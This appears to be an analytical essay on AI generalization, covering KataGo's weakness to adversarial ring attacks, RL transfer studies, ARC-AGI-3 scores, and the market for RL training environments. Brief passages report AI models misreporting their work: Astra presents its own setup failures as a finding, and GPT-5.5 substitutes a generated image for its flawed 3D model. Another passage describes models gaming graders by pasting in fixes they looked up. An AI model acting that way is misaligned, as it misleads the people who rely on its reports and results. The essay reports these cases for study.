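In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new adversary forms a group, KataGo surrounds that group with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but takes none. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program still predicts a win with high confidence, even many moves after its loss has become irreversible. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72%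 when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs can easily beat the adversary. Expert players learned to use the trick without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

This fits the definition closely. KataGo plays superbly in new games against strong opponents, including people it never trained against, but it trained against copies of itself, which hardly ever built such rings. Unlike in ordinary use, somebody searched for the weakness, and normal opponents might never have exposed it.

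Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses, one of which KataGo's developer had already tried. From December 2022, the developer started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the attack. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a network trained this way beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games, even without looking ahead. But further training of the adversary produced variants of the ring attack that still worked. One beat the network of December 2023 in 65% of games. The developer added examples of that attack too, but another variant then won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even though that network examined 65,536 positions per move and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

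Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at a lower but still superhuman setting.

In a more systematic defense, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary, trained with about a quarter of KataGo's training computation, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. So the defense made attacks harder but didn't teach KataGo the general idea of a ring in danger. People find all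 the variants about equally easy to defend against.

The remaining defense was a change of architecture. KataGo's developer had suspected that convolutional networks evaluate a group's safety with a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer to professional strength through self-play, but it still lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. They concluded that the convolutional design was not the cause and that self-play was a likely one, because it gives little incentive to explore strange positions.

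Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In positions from 24 of Wang's games, the attack had a 24% chance of success against the mixed network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and Tseng's results show that defending against a known attack is easier than defending against a new one.

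Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. If the convolutional network still had the same weakness, self-play can't be the whole explanation. A simpler possibility is that large rings in danger are rare in games between good players, human or machine, so a network learns little about them from either kind of training.

### Sutskever's two claims

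Ilya Sutskever gave a similar account of language models when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lagged far behind. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces another. When the user asks it to fix the second bug, it brings back the first.

Sutskever's main explanation is that developers want good evaluation results when they release a model, so they choose RL environments that would help with those evaluations. He thinks they do this inadvertently.

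He then compared two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

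This account combines two separate claims. The first is that developers choose training environments that resemble the evaluations, so the evaluations overstate how well a model will do in ordinary work. The second is that models generalize too little from what they learn. The choice of environments would do little harm if models generalized well, because someone who had really learned to program from contest problems could also maintain a company's code. Weak generalization would matter less if the environments covered the work people want done.

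The remedies also differ. Patel suggested that developers could add environments that teach good judgment and good software design, or look for a way of learning in which practice in one environment improves ability in others. The five-premise argument depends mainly on the claim about selection. Sutskever considers the claim about the learner more fundamental, which puts him closer to those who blame the algorithm.

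His evidence for it is that people learn reliably even in mathematics and programming. Evolution may have prepared us for seeing and walking, he argues, but not for skills that hardly existed until recently, so people probably just have a better learning algorithm. Like Byrnes, he points to how fast teenagers learn to drive, and he suggests that they can correct themselves because they have a robust sense of how well they are doing, which RL researchers call a value function. But he does not think the lack of one is the fundamental problem, since a model could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but is not free to discuss them.

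The students' story supports the claim about the learner better than the claim about selection. The second student does well later because she has talent, which is also why 100 hours were enough. The first student's extra 9,900 hours probably did him no harm, but they make his contest results weaker evidence of talent. The same is true of a model's score after millions of practice problems.

KataGo's original weakness at Go looks like a problem of selection, because its training contained so few endangered rings. Its later failures look more like weak generalization. By then KataGo had practiced with many such rings and learned to handle them, but it still lost when the rings were slightly different.

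### Training in one environment and testing in others

Because language models have broad pretraining, they might carry more over from one environment to another than a Go program could. Xi and colleagues tested this with the same five environments and two model sizes they used in their experiment on the order of tasks. They trained each model in one environment, then tested it in the other four without further training. The table shows the change in score, in points out of 100.

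| Trained in | 3B, same environment | 3B, average of other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, average of other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA (questions) | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting) | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld (chores) | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
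| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

On average, the models improved 12 to 15 times as much in the training environment as they did elsewhere. All the test tasks were new to the models, so memorization does not explain the difference. Skill carried over very well within an environment. When the 7B model trained only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

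Scores still rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unseen environment. In one of the best cases, training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, which brought up irrelevant products. Practice at answering questions with a search engine taught it to search for the important details. But a model trained on AlfWorld's chores did not learn this, and on SearchQA it kept repeating nearly the same search.

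After RL training on BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the model came to depend on that list, so it could no longer choose valid actions in an environment without one. This overfitting to the interface doesn't show up in the BabyAI score, because a model that reads the list can score as well as one that works out which actions are possible. Only testing in a different environment shows which kind of model RL has produced.

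The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same training nearly doubled the 3B model's WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4. The 3B model's AlfWorld score fell instead, from 13.2 to 4.5, while the 7B model's rose slightly. If dependence on the list were the full explanation, we would expect both models' scores to fall in the same environments.

These results support premise 4 for small models, but they are weaker evidence for Sutskever's comparison with people, because no people were tested. Someone who spent a week learning to shop efficiently online would probably not get much better at household chores either, so a small average gain on other tasks is not clearly worse than human learning. The drops in performance do seem worse, because a week of moving around a grid would not make a person forget how to shop.

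### Which environments do the least damage

Some environments may cause more of this damage than others, and developers would like to know which ones before they train. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of an environment that predict the damage. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time, tested it in the others and repeated every run three times. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (simulated laboratory experiments) and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck).

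The untrained model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so before RL the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, training it to imitate examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The table below gives the results from this starting point. The last column is the average change in success rate over the three other environments, calculated from the published scores.

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Change in same environment | Average change elsewhere |
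|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All 12 scores in unseen environments fell, whereas most of those in Xi's experiment rose. This may be because the models started from different points. Liu's model had already learned something about three of the four environments, so it had more skill to lose.

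Liu and colleagues found that two properties of the environments were better guides than realism to how much a model lost. One is how much information the model must take in at each step, which they measured by the length of the observations. The other is how much planning the tasks require, which they measured by the length of the attempts. SciWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld's observations are short. Realism did not predict the size of the drop. ALFWorld's chores resemble SciWorld's experiments far more than Sokoban's box-pushing puzzles do, but training on ALFWorld cut the SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on Sokoban cut it only to 13.0%.

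With only four environments, some pair of properties was likely to fit by chance. The measure of planning, the average number of steps, also partly reflects how often the model failed, because failed attempts counted as 50 steps, the maximum. The averages for ALFWorld and SciWorld differ by just 1.5 steps. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence as indicative rather than conclusive.

Another possible explanation for the results in the table is that models lost more elsewhere when they gained more in training. To test this, the researchers trained for longer on Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's. The average loss elsewhere rose from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still well below ALFWorld's 6.7. The choice of environment therefore seems to matter, but so does the amount of training. Extra training on SciWorld nearly doubled the loss elsewhere, from 2.2 to 4.0 points.

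Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the damage by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the attempts, without changing the tasks. In a household task, this might be a remark that the wall is blue or a description of a monitor showing a shopping page. For the model trained on WebShop, the added text reduced the average drop in other environments from 4.7 points to 0.3. For the models trained on ALFWorld and Sokoban, the improvement was only a little over one point. Gains in the training environments changed little.

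Adding irrelevant text is an easy and useful remedy, but it helped most in WebShop, where the observations were already long. If ALFWorld's problem was its short observations, the added text should have helped more there than in WebShop. Perhaps irrelevant text works mainly by making superficial patterns unreliable, however long the original observation is.

Another remedy is to let the model reason in words before each action. The model trained on Sokoban gained 60.7 points there without reasoning and 35.7 with it, but without reasoning it did worse in every other environment. Its success rate in ALFWorld was 9.2% without reasoning and 20.0% with it. After training on ALFWorld, the difference in WebShop was larger, at 1.0% without reasoning and 30.5% with it. A model that acts without reasoning can apparently learn patterns that work very well in one environment but don't carry over to others.

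Some of that difference may arise because the researchers also turned reasoning off during testing, and a model may do worse in an unfamiliar environment just because it can't reason first. There were exceptions, such as models trained on WebShop, which did better on Sokoban without reasoning. The Sokoban result is still a clear warning that a higher score in training can come with less general ability.

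### Does RL preserve general ability better than imitation?

RL reinforces some of a model's own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model toward text that someone else may have written. RL might therefore disturb existing abilities less, and most of the evidence suggests that it does. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Huan and colleagues, which found that RL preserved more general ability than supervised fine-tuning on tasks that need a single answer. Xi and colleagues cite several other comparisons with similar results, although some of the work they review also found that RL can narrow the range of things a model tries.

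In Xi's experiments, RL in a second environment sometimes had little effect on performance in the first. When the 7B model was trained on WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than with TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Other pairs did worse. For example, training on SearchQA after TextCraft lowered the TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6.

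Liu and colleagues' results suggest that imitation before RL helps a model keep the abilities its examples cover but makes other abilities easier to lose in later training. They compared their model, which had imitated examples that included WebShop but not Sokoban, with a version that had only had a short period of RL on WebShop. When both then trained on Sokoban, their model's WebShop score fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the other version's fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. After training on WebShop, their model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other version's stayed at about 12.5%.

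The evidence in favor of RL is mostly about forgetting, so it does little to answer Sutskever's complaint that models generalize badly. A model could keep all its old abilities through RL and still learn nothing that helps on tasks outside its training.

### Adding more environments

If training on BabyAI makes a model much worse at shopping, developers can train it on shopping as well. In Xi's experiments, the 7B model that had fallen to 10.3 on WebShop rose to 83.6 after training there, and its BabyAI score also rose slightly. Training on all five environments, either mixed together or one after another, gave good results in all of them.

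However, the recovery came from training on WebShop itself, so it is evidence that developers can cover more situations, not that models generalize to new ones. With all five environments in training, there was no unseen environment left to test. The runs with two environments are more informative because three remained unseen. Across all 20 ordered pairs in the published results, scores in those three rose by an average of about 3.8 points over the original model, compared with 3.4 in the unseen environments after training on one. Doubling the number of training environments made almost no difference to the average gain.

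The choice of environments made a much larger difference. Training on AlfWorld and then SearchQA raised scores in the three unseen environments by an average of 15.1 points, while AlfWorld and then WebShop lowered them by 4.9. Order also mattered. Training on BabyAI before SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, compared with 25.0 for the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's helpful feedback makes it a good preparation for SearchQA's stricter rules. There are too few pairs to draw general rules from, but the results do support premise 3, because they would have been hard to predict from descriptions of the environments.

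All of these models are small, and the environments are simple text worlds. Xi's larger model transferred no more on average than the smaller one, but a step from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters is too short to show a trend. Frontier models are much larger, and their developers train them on many more environments. Two environments may also be too few to make a general method easier to learn than separate tricks, just as a few hundred levels were too few in CoinRun.

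## What tests in unfamiliar situations show

The small models in those experiments often did worse when their surroundings changed, but the strongest models of 2026 have trained in far more environments and may be less brittle. Testing this is difficult because few situations are unfamiliar to a model that has read much of the internet. The most serious attempt is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 new games invented by the ARC Prize Foundation. Every leading model scored under 1% in March 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. The March scores therefore no longer support premise 4, though how to interpret Astra's score depends on how the model achieved it.

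### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid, but nobody explains what these do or how to win. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and some pursue goals. The designers also tested whether games were too similar, which they considered true of two games if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs.

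Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public ones should help only a little.

For each level that a model finishes, it receives a score of

min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is a human baseline, roughly the median for people who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

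The models tested in March scored under 1% because they made very little progress through the games. Squaring makes the scoring harsh, but it doesn't explain scores that low. The foundation stops a model when it reaches five times the baseline, so a model gets at least 4% of the credit for any level it finishes. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game would score about 0.3% if it was as slow as the rules allow and 6.7% if it matched the baseline.

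The foundation also says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average tester scored about 48% on the public games. A score near 100% is therefore much better than an ordinary person's.

### How the spring models failed

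The table combines the foundation's results on the 55 commercial test games with a score for Claude Opus 5 that OpenAI published when it released Astra. The results are for the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies.

| Model | Result from 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | March | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% |
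| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | By September | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

To find out what had gone wrong in the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the public games, using coding models to look for patterns and checking the findings by hand. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models most often saw what an action did but not how it could help them win. In a painting game, Opus noticed by its fourth move that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another made it pour or dip paint. To win, it had to turn the container and then dip it to copy a picture in the corner, but it never put the two observations together and scored zero.

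The models also wasted moves testing theories from *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Sokoban* and other games that the new ones slightly resembled. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were *Breakout*. This is close to what premise 4 describes, because the patterns the models had learned in training matched the new games only superficially.

Winning a level could also mislead the models. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing things and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

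In July, OpenAI found another cause of low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on simple puzzle games. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

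OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still available, and with compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. When it turned on both settings for ARC-AGI-3, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

Forgetting could explain some of the spring failures. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but then went back to considering *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*, as a player who had forgotten the answer might. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for Opus's failures, because Opus held on to wrong theories for too long. Remembering more of its reasoning might even have made that worse.

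Sol's dependence on its earlier reasoning is arguably overfitting, since it always had that reasoning in training and the harness removed it. The small model that came to rely on BabyAI's list of actions had a similar problem. But a person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also play badly, even with a notebook, so Sol's brittleness is fairly mild.

### What explains Astra's score

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that used OpenAI's two settings, and its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness. That is fair for this 37-point gain, but Sol had scored only 7.8% with the standard harness, so most of the improvement since July came from the model.

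OpenAI's settings also contain no information about the games. Some harnesses contain hand-written strategies, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on one game but left it at zero on another. The foundation concludes that this kind of engineering does not carry over to unseen games. OpenAI uses its two settings in ordinary products, and it said at Astra's launch that they do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

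ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, and they support OpenAI's account of the forgetting. With OpenAI's settings, the level hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest level but, oddly, did better with reasoning off (35.2%) than at the lowest level (17.5%). Perhaps when Astra could not reason privately, it reasoned in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps. At the lowest level, it would have reasoned briefly in private and then lost the result.

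Whether Astra had practiced on similar games is harder to assess. The foundation believes that models did practice on puzzles similar to those in its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of colored-grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, though the prompt had not mentioned the benchmark or its color code.

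Developers could do something similar with games. According to commenters in a Hacker News thread, one of the ARC-AGI-3 researchers expected a leading model to master the benchmark in about a year, "though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". It took about six months. In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributed Astra's abilities to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentioned targeted training for professional environments. It did not say whether Astra had trained on games like ARC-AGI-3's. Its statement about the harness settings doesn't answer that question, because a general-purpose harness can run a specially trained model.

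But Astra would not have learned the rules of the hidden games even from a great deal of practice. It could have learned good habits, such as trying each key, writing down what the key does and checking its predictions. Astra clearly has such habits. It invented a compact notation for its notes, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to keep track of mechanisms and plan several moves ahead.

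In another test, Astra could write and run code while playing a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It began with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat, one for predicting the patrols, and one for comparing its predictions with what happened. The spring models had mostly failed to build and correct this kind of working theory.

If these habits came from practice on thousands of artificial games, Astra would resemble the CoinRun agents, which began to succeed on new levels after training on thousands of others. That would still be generalization, but mainly from some puzzle games to others. Results from commercial games are slightly better evidence of a broader ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty.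 Sol also won a randomized challenge in the sequel, which came out after Sol's training data ended. However, the original game is popular, and the models' training data may include a lot of advice about it.

With OpenAI's settings, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that an AI might solve a game but would need much more exploration than people. Sutskever and Byrnes both argue that people learn from less experience than machines do. Astra needed less experience than people once a game had started, but its training took vastly more data than a person's childhood provides.

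The measure also counts only moves, so Astra's thinking time between them did not affect its score. Running Astra on 55 games cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $20.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and helped found ARC Prize, has become more optimistic. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". ARC Prize argued in an April 2026 paper, which credits him as benchmark designer, that models could reason well only in domains where they had enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers. After Astra's release, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and that he now expected AGI sooner.

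ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, was impressed too, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody knew how robust the ability was. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

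The evidence suggests that Astra has a real ability to learn unfamiliar games, that better memory helped it show this ability, and that practice on similar games may have helped create it. A strong version of premise 4, that current training leaves models helpless whenever the details are new, is now false. A weaker version could still be true of situations that give less feedback than the games in ARC-AGI-3, where a player with a wrong theory soon makes a move that doesn't work.

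### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes its 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

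When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the improvement may come from a better setup, in which a second agent criticizes the work and the first revises it. The testers also let Fable 5 spend $150 per project, three times the usual limit. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so 15.8% probably understates what AI can do now.

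The briefs were new to the models, but the kinds of work were ordinary. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked crude. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its 3D model, which was misshapen.

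The models' success rate was the same or slightly higher on projects that would take a person longer. They could finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes where a person would need hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Uneven training or weakness at using graphical software would produce this pattern, but a general lack of intelligence probably would not.

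Training on this sort of work might be scarce because the work is hard to grade automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for earlier models matched that of human judges. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.3%. A developer who used such a judge as a grader in RL would sometimes reward work that no client would pay for.

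Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to an ordinary job. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria for an employee's work. Even so, Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The November test included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none of the six models met the employee standard.

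The most revealing failure in October was Astra's, in a task that required running a small pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the models' token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In the maze game, where a wrong prediction would show up within a few moves, Astra had written a program to check its predictions. The pilot experiment gave no such feedback, so to catch the mistake Astra needed to suspect its own setup, as an experienced researcher would on seeing so many empty answers.

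People rarely write down this kind of competence, so missing training material is a reasonable explanation. Some of the other failures may come from a lack of local knowledge. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered graphic, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean one. The designer presumably had long experience with that style, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would do against a capable person in their first week.

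The tasks that models fail are also changing quickly. In February, an Epoch researcher tried AI on several of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. By October, Fable 5.1 could make a routine chart well enough that Epoch partly automated the task and removed it from the test.

### Robots

Language models' success at controlling robots is more surprising, because controlling a body is very different from writing text or code. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a ranking of robot controllers by the evaluation company Playground, places language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Playground credits the recent speed of progress to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

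Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. In August 2026, the best system could do a quarter of their tasks reliably, meaning at least four times out of five. By November, that share had risen to 43%. In the year before August, it had risen by only eight percentage points, with no measurable progress on tasks that require precision. Results on those tasks have since improved too. But the robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

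The remaining failures could come from a lack of physical experience in training, but also from slow reactions or poor vision. The successes are harder to reconcile with premise 4. If the language models had little training with robots, they applied a great deal of what they learned in other domains. If their developers trained them heavily on robot tasks, the result shows only that language models can learn to control robots when someone provides the right environments.

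## Building environments by hand and by machine

AI developers now buy many of their RL environments from specialist companies, build others themselves, and use language models to write some of the tasks. If they can afford to cover enough kinds of work, premise 3 is much weaker, because a developer who trains on nearly everything doesn't need to know in advance which environments matter.

### What developers buy

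By January 2026, more than 35 companies were selling RL environments, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). (This is the industry analyst Dylan Patel, not the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.) Some of these companies copy websites. They might hire programmers to reproduce a food-delivery site, so that a model can practice ordering meals without placing real orders. A copy costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Larger products cost more, and one of the people Barber and Denain interviewed mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of the office chat program Slack. Developers can also combine copies, so that a model halfway through a programming job might get a message in the imitation Slack asking for a different feature.

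The copies are cheap because developers can reuse them for later models. Five hundred copies at $20,000 each would cost $10 million. Tasks cost more in total because a developer needs so many of them, usually at $200 to $2,000 each. A very complex programming task can occasionally cost $20,000. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

Programming tasks are the easiest to produce in bulk, because programmers have already written tests for their own code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks. Its makers started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source software. They kept changes that came with tests, and had a language model work out how to install each program. They then checked that at least one test failed before the change and that every test that had failed passed afterwards. Only 21,336 tasks survived, fewer than 5%. Another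 method is to have a model plant a subtle bug in working code and keep the result if a test now fails. Kourabi and Patel think that the leading developers combine both methods, and that companies are buying failed startups just for their private code.

Office work rarely comes with tests, so to make a tax task, for example, a developer hires an accountant to write the problem, the expected answer and a list of criteria for scoring attempts. Barber and Denain's interviewees nevertheless expected rapid growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Mathematics tasks are easy to make, but demand for them may be shrinking. One founder said that what models learn from them carries over less well to other abilities.

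The interviewees worried most about cheating. For example, if a developer copies a software project as it stood before someone fixed a bug, but forgets to delete the record of later changes, the model can look up the fix, paste it in and pass the tests. Founders said it takes many rounds of revision to make a grader that models can't fool, even though models now cheat less than they did a year earlier.

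This makes it hard to expand production quickly, even for a developer with a large budget. One founder said that experts are not especially hard to find, but managing them and checking their work is difficult. Contractors may have a language model write the tasks they are paid to write. One researcher at an AI company complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Another founder said that the company's revenue was limited only by how hard it was to make more tasks that were good enough.

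### The cost of 100,000 tasks

At $2,000 each, 100,000 tasks cost $200 million, and the developer must also pay for the computation to train on them. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the cost of that computation for a typical task of the near future. They assumed 500,000 tokens per rollout at $15 per million tokens, or $7.50 per rollout. With 64 rollouts, training on a task once costs $480, and using it in five training runs costs $2,400. For 100,000 tasks, the computation costs $240 million, which raises the total to $440 million.

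Large developers can afford this. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, and OpenAI's projected spending on research computation for 2026 was about $19 billion.

The computation estimate is much less certain than the price of the tasks. Erdil and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that sells environments, and their figure supports their argument that developers should buy expensive ones. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast, and in their experience advanced tasks at the time took about 100,000. The $15 was what xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output, which they used because they reasoned that computation spent on training could have served paying customers. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, estimated that a long rollout costs only $0.10 to $1. He explained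 in the comments that many tasks are short and that the price to customers may be three times what the computation costs.

A training run from late 2026 provides a check. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that Reflection AI trained its model Beam with RL on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, generating more than 100 million rollouts. That is about 7 million chip-hours, or at most about four minutes on one chip per rollout. Assuming a chip-hour costs $4, each rollout cost at most about $0.28.

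| Estimate | Cost per rollout | Per task, at 320 rollouts | For 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 500,000 tokens | $7.50 | $2,400 | $240 million |
| Same method, 100,000 tokens | $1.50 | $480 | $48 million |
| Greenblatt | $0.10 to $1 | $32 to $320 | $3 million to $32 million |
| Beam, at $4 per chip-hour | up to $0.28 | up to $90 | up to $9 million |

Beam's figures fit Greenblatt's range, but they are averages over all its tasks, and a rollout that takes a model several hours would cost far more.

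The difference affects which tasks are worth buying. Erdil and colleagues compare using cheap tasks in an expensive training run to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. Suppose that half of all $200 tasks are broken but only a tenth of $2,000 tasks are. If training on a task costs $2,400, each sound task costs $5,200 in total when buying the cheap kind and about $4,900 when buying the expensive kind. If training costs $90, the totals are $580 and about $2,300, so the cheap tasks are a much better deal. These totals assume that a broken task only wastes money. A task whose grader the model can fool also teaches the model to cheat, which is a good reason to pay for quality even when computation is cheap.

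These prices are from 2025 and early 2026. In December 2026, Lambert wrote that developers were using about a million environments to train agents, and that RL on balance used more computation than pretraining. Beam's RL took at least 1.7 times as many chip-hours as its pretraining. If each environment contained only one task, as is common in programming, a million of them would cost $200 million to $2 billion at the prices Barber and Denain heard. The real cost was probably lower, since methods like SWE-rebench's produce thousands of tasks with little human work.

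### A task for every skill

People disagree about what all this buying shows. Beren Millidge takes it as a sign that something is missing. He argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data account for most of what researchers have measured as improvement in learning algorithms. Researchers usually measure that improvement by how much less computation a newer model needs to reach a given score, and better data also reduce the computation needed.

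Millidge compares the current approach to the expert systems of the 1980s, for which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules. Developers now pay specialists for worked examples and train models to imitate them. He argues that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need experts to spell out every skill.

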